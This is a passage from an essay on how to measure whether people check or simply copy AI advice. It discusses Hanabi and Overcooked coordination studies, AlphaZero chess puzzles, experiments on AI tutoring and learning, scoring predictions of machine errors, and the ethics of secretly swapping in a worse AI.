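But none of the four models tested ever gave the person the first move without recommending a direction. When the person started closer, 93% of the directions that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed led towards the exit. A person who always obeyed would have made nearly all of the team's moves, but only by copying the model's directions. The four human players had also helped write the paper, so the results are weak evidence of how other people would behave.

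The card game Hanabi comes closer to a real division of information. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees the partner's cards but not their own. Together, they try to build a stack from 1 to 5 in each colour. They can tell each other about their hands only through a limited number of hints, each of which points out all of the partner's cards of one colour or one number. An AI partner can't play well without hints from the person.

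Players read more into a hint than its literal meaning. Suppose a partner points to one card and says it is blue. The blue stack has reached 3, and the only blue cards the player can't account for are a 2, two 4s and a 5. Taken literally, the hint leaves a 50% chance that the card won't fit on the stack. But the partner probably had a reason for pointing it out now, so an experienced player might well play it.

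*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) analysed 2,040 recorded games of Hanabi between 228 people and three AI partners from 2017. Two of the AIs, Full and Intentional, choose hints by reasoning about what the person will do with them, and the third, Outer, doesn't. For every card a person played, the researchers calculated the chance of failure from the literal hints and the visible cards. They also worked out what would have happened if the person had always played the most recently hinted card, which is the closest equivalent in Hanabi to copying the AI's answer.

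| AI partner | Failures predicted from literal hints | Actual failures | Failures if playing the last-hinted card |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 17.2% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 19.8% |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 39.8% |

People playing with AI partners failed two to five percentage points less often than they would have by treating every hint as an order, so they used some judgement of their own. In a separate set of games between human partners, the difference was much larger (5.3% against 26.7%). Two of the 228 participants made more than half of the plays with AI partners, which is one reason for caution.

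The AI's plays are evidence of what the people contributed. Full's plays failed 15.4% of the time, although the literal hints implied a failure rate of 32.3%. If Full used only what had happened in the game, the people must have given it extra information through their choice of hints and plays. Outer and Intentional almost never played a card that might fail, so their results can't show whether people gave them such information.

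A person can give a machine a fact it lacks and still not check its answer. A traveller who tells a machine when her meeting ends improves its answer, but if she then books whatever train it suggests, she may end up in the wrong city.

Researchers often test coordination between people and AI with the video game Overcooked, in which players prepare and deliver dishes in a shared kitchen. The person and the AI move at the same time, so the person has to stay out of the AI's way and notice which step comes next. In *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), 24 people earned 22% to 47% more joint reward with a new AI partner than with a baseline AI.

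That is good evidence that the new AI is a better partner, but joint reward doesn't show how much the person did. In a kitchen where one cook can reach everything, a fast AI could make every dish while the person stands in a corner. Experimenters can test for this by running some games in which the person doesn't move. The AI also gives no advice, so the game can't test whether the person would notice bad advice.

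### Taking the machine away

People who have learned something from a machine should be able to use it without the machine. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested this with four grandmasters and AlphaZero, which may have found chess ideas that people haven't.

The researchers searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns of activity that go with particular plans. They kept the patterns that didn't appear in human games and helped another AI choose moves, then turned them into chess puzzles. In one puzzle, most players would continue on the king's side by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. The grandmasters tried puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried again. All four matched AlphaZero's choices more often than before.

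The grandmasters had to apply AlphaZero's ideas on their own, which someone who only copied its moves couldn't do. But the study compares the same four players before and after they learned the ideas, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Schut and colleagues also measured success by agreement with AlphaZero, so a player who had perfectly learned an unsound idea would still get a high score.

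Pupils who practise with a chatbot can do much better during practice and worse afterwards. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment ran in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, and its four 90-minute maths sessions covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum.

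One group practised with GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. A second used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. A third had only textbooks and notes. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

| | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
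| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | about the same |

Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used GPT-4 as a "crutch". Pupils who used GPT Tutor, the guarded version, did best in practice by a wide margin but learned about as much as pupils with no AI. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), a paper on a campus AI tutor, likewise notes that the guarded version reduced the harm without producing a gain. Practice scores with a machine measure the team's performance, so even a large improvement in them may not mean that the person has become more capable.

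Other experiments have found that AI helps people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without AI. The students took one test without AI immediately afterward and another a week later. Those who had used AI scored higher on the first test, and a smaller advantage remained on the second. The advantage lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them.

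Students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and looking for information, which may explain why they did better. The AI took over the writing, but the tests were about the topic. In the Turkish study, the AI could solve the problems for students, and problem solving was the skill the exam tested. The difference between tutoring and automatic writing is less certain than the overall effect. Contractor and Reyes randomly assigned access to AI, but if students chose how to use it, the more interested students may have chosen tutoring and would have remembered more anyway.

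*On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* also discusses a physics experiment by Kestin and colleagues, in which students learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class. The results of all these studies depend on what the AI did for the students, so an experimenter can't assume that practising with a machine weakens or strengthens people's own skills.

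### What an unaided test can't tell

An exam without the machine measures what people can do alone, but supervising a machine requires them to judge its answers, and people can be good at one and bad at the other.

Suppose a machine answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong. David could answer 90% of the questions correctly by himself, but he is busy and accepts everything the machine says. Carla could answer only 40%, but she catches 7 of the 10 wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 3 of the right ones. David would score far higher than Carla on an exam taken without the machine, even though he lets through 10 errors and she lets through 3.

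Both kinds of people exist. Some chess players can spot a bad move but couldn't have found a good one, and some participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments accepted a chatbot's wrong answers to puzzles they could probably have solved alone.

The exam result still matters, because people catch mistakes partly by using what they know. Suppose a pupil can solve 30% of a set of problems and recognises the machine's errors only on those problems. If practising with a chatbot reduces that share by a sixth, to 25%, she will miss errors she would have caught before. This loss would occur only if she was already checking the machine's answers, and an exam can't measure whether she was.

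An experimenter with enough time can give people the exam and also measure how well the same people tell right advice from wrong. If the exam scores closely predict that ability, later studies of the same task could use the exam alone, which is easier to run. Otherwise, they need a test that involves the machine.

### Predicting the machine's errors

One such test is to ask people to predict where the machine will go wrong. Predictions made from the question alone show whether people know the machine's strengths and weaknesses, while predictions made after also seeing its answer show whether they can judge that particular answer.

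In either version, participants state the probability that the machine is right. The experimenter can score this with the Brier score, the average of

(*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the machine is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Someone who knows only that the machine is right 90% of the time should always say 90%, which scores 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81, or 0.09.

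Suppose another participant divides 100 answers into two groups. She gives 80 of them a 97% chance of being right, and 78 are. She gives the other 20 a 60% chance, and 12 are right. Her Brier score is about 0.068, a quarter lower than 0.09. Both participants think the machine is right about nine times out of ten, but only she has some idea which answers are doubtful.

Stating a low probability has no consequences for participants, and they may doubt an answer but follow it anyway. To give the predictions consequences, the experimenter could let each participant send ten of the 100 answers to an expert for correction, then pay them according to how many answers are right at the end. Sending ten answers at random would catch one of the ten errors on average. The participant who found 20 doubtful answers, 8 of them wrong, would catch an average of 4 errors by sending ten of those 20 at random.

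Asking people to look for errors will make some of them more careful than usual. A good score therefore shows that they can recognise errors, but not that they normally try to. The experimenter should collect the predictions after the main task, or from a separate group, and compare them with how often people followed wrong advice when nobody had mentioned errors.

### Changing the machine without warning

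To see what people do normally, the experimenter can replace the machine with a worse one partway through without telling participants. They might answer 30 questions with a machine that is right 95% of the time and another 30 with one that is right 60% of the time but looks and writes the same. Someone who copies will go on following all of its advice, while someone who checks should reject more of it and may then grow suspicious and check harder.

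How quickly should a careful person notice? Suppose she checks every answer, catches 60% of errors and never rejects a right answer. With the good machine, she finds an error in 3% of answers, and with the bad one in 24%. Each error she finds makes it 8 times as likely (0.24/0.03) that the machine has got worse. Each answer in which she finds nothing multiplies the odds by 0.76/0.97, or about 0.78. If she starts with a 5% suspicion and finds 3 errors in 12 answers, her odds become

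(1/19) × 8³ × 0.78⁹ ≈ 3 to 1,

or about 75%. So she should suspect a change after about a dozen questions, and a second half of 30 questions gives her plenty of time. With a smaller drop in quality, from 95% to 85%, she would need far more.

Some participants should keep the good machine throughout as a control, because people may also check more or less as they get tired or bored. If participants learn after each question whether the advice was right, they can notice the change without examining any answer, so the study then tests whether they keep track of the machine's record rather than whether they check its answers.

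Swapping partners could also show whether the Hanabi players treat hints as instructions or have adapted to a particular partner. Fukushima and colleagues suggest this test because their data can't distinguish the two. If a player is switched from Full to Outer without warning and still plays every card Outer hints at, she is probably following instructions. If she soon becomes more careful, she has noticed something about the partner.

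An unannounced swap is a form of deception, and an ethics committee should review it beforehand. The experimenter can limit the deception by withholding information instead of saying anything false. She could tell participants that the AI's quality may vary during the study, without saying when. She shouldn't tell them that it is right 95% of the time and then replace it with a less accurate one. The warning will probably make participants a little more alert, but that is acceptable in return for honest consent.

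Participants who trusted the machine shouldn't earn less because of the swap. If pay depends on accuracy, the experimenter can pay everyone at least what they would have earned with the good machine, and tell them so only at the end. She should then explain the swap, correct every wrong answer they saw, and let them withdraw their data. The corrections matter most when the answers concern health, law or money, because people may later act on a wrong answer.

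Studies that withdraw the machine can also do harm. The pupils who practised with GPT Base were worse prepared for an exam on part of their real curriculum. Researchers who expect this can offer affected pupils extra lessons afterwards. To protect people outside the study, Nargund and colleagues had participants use special research accounts to play against computer opponents, so nobody unknowingly faced a player with an AI partner.

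Some swaps are unacceptable even if the person using the machine consents. If a hospital secretly gave its doctors a worse diagnostic system, patients who had not consented would suffer the consequences of every error the doctors missed. The hospital can instead run the same test on old cases with known outcomes.
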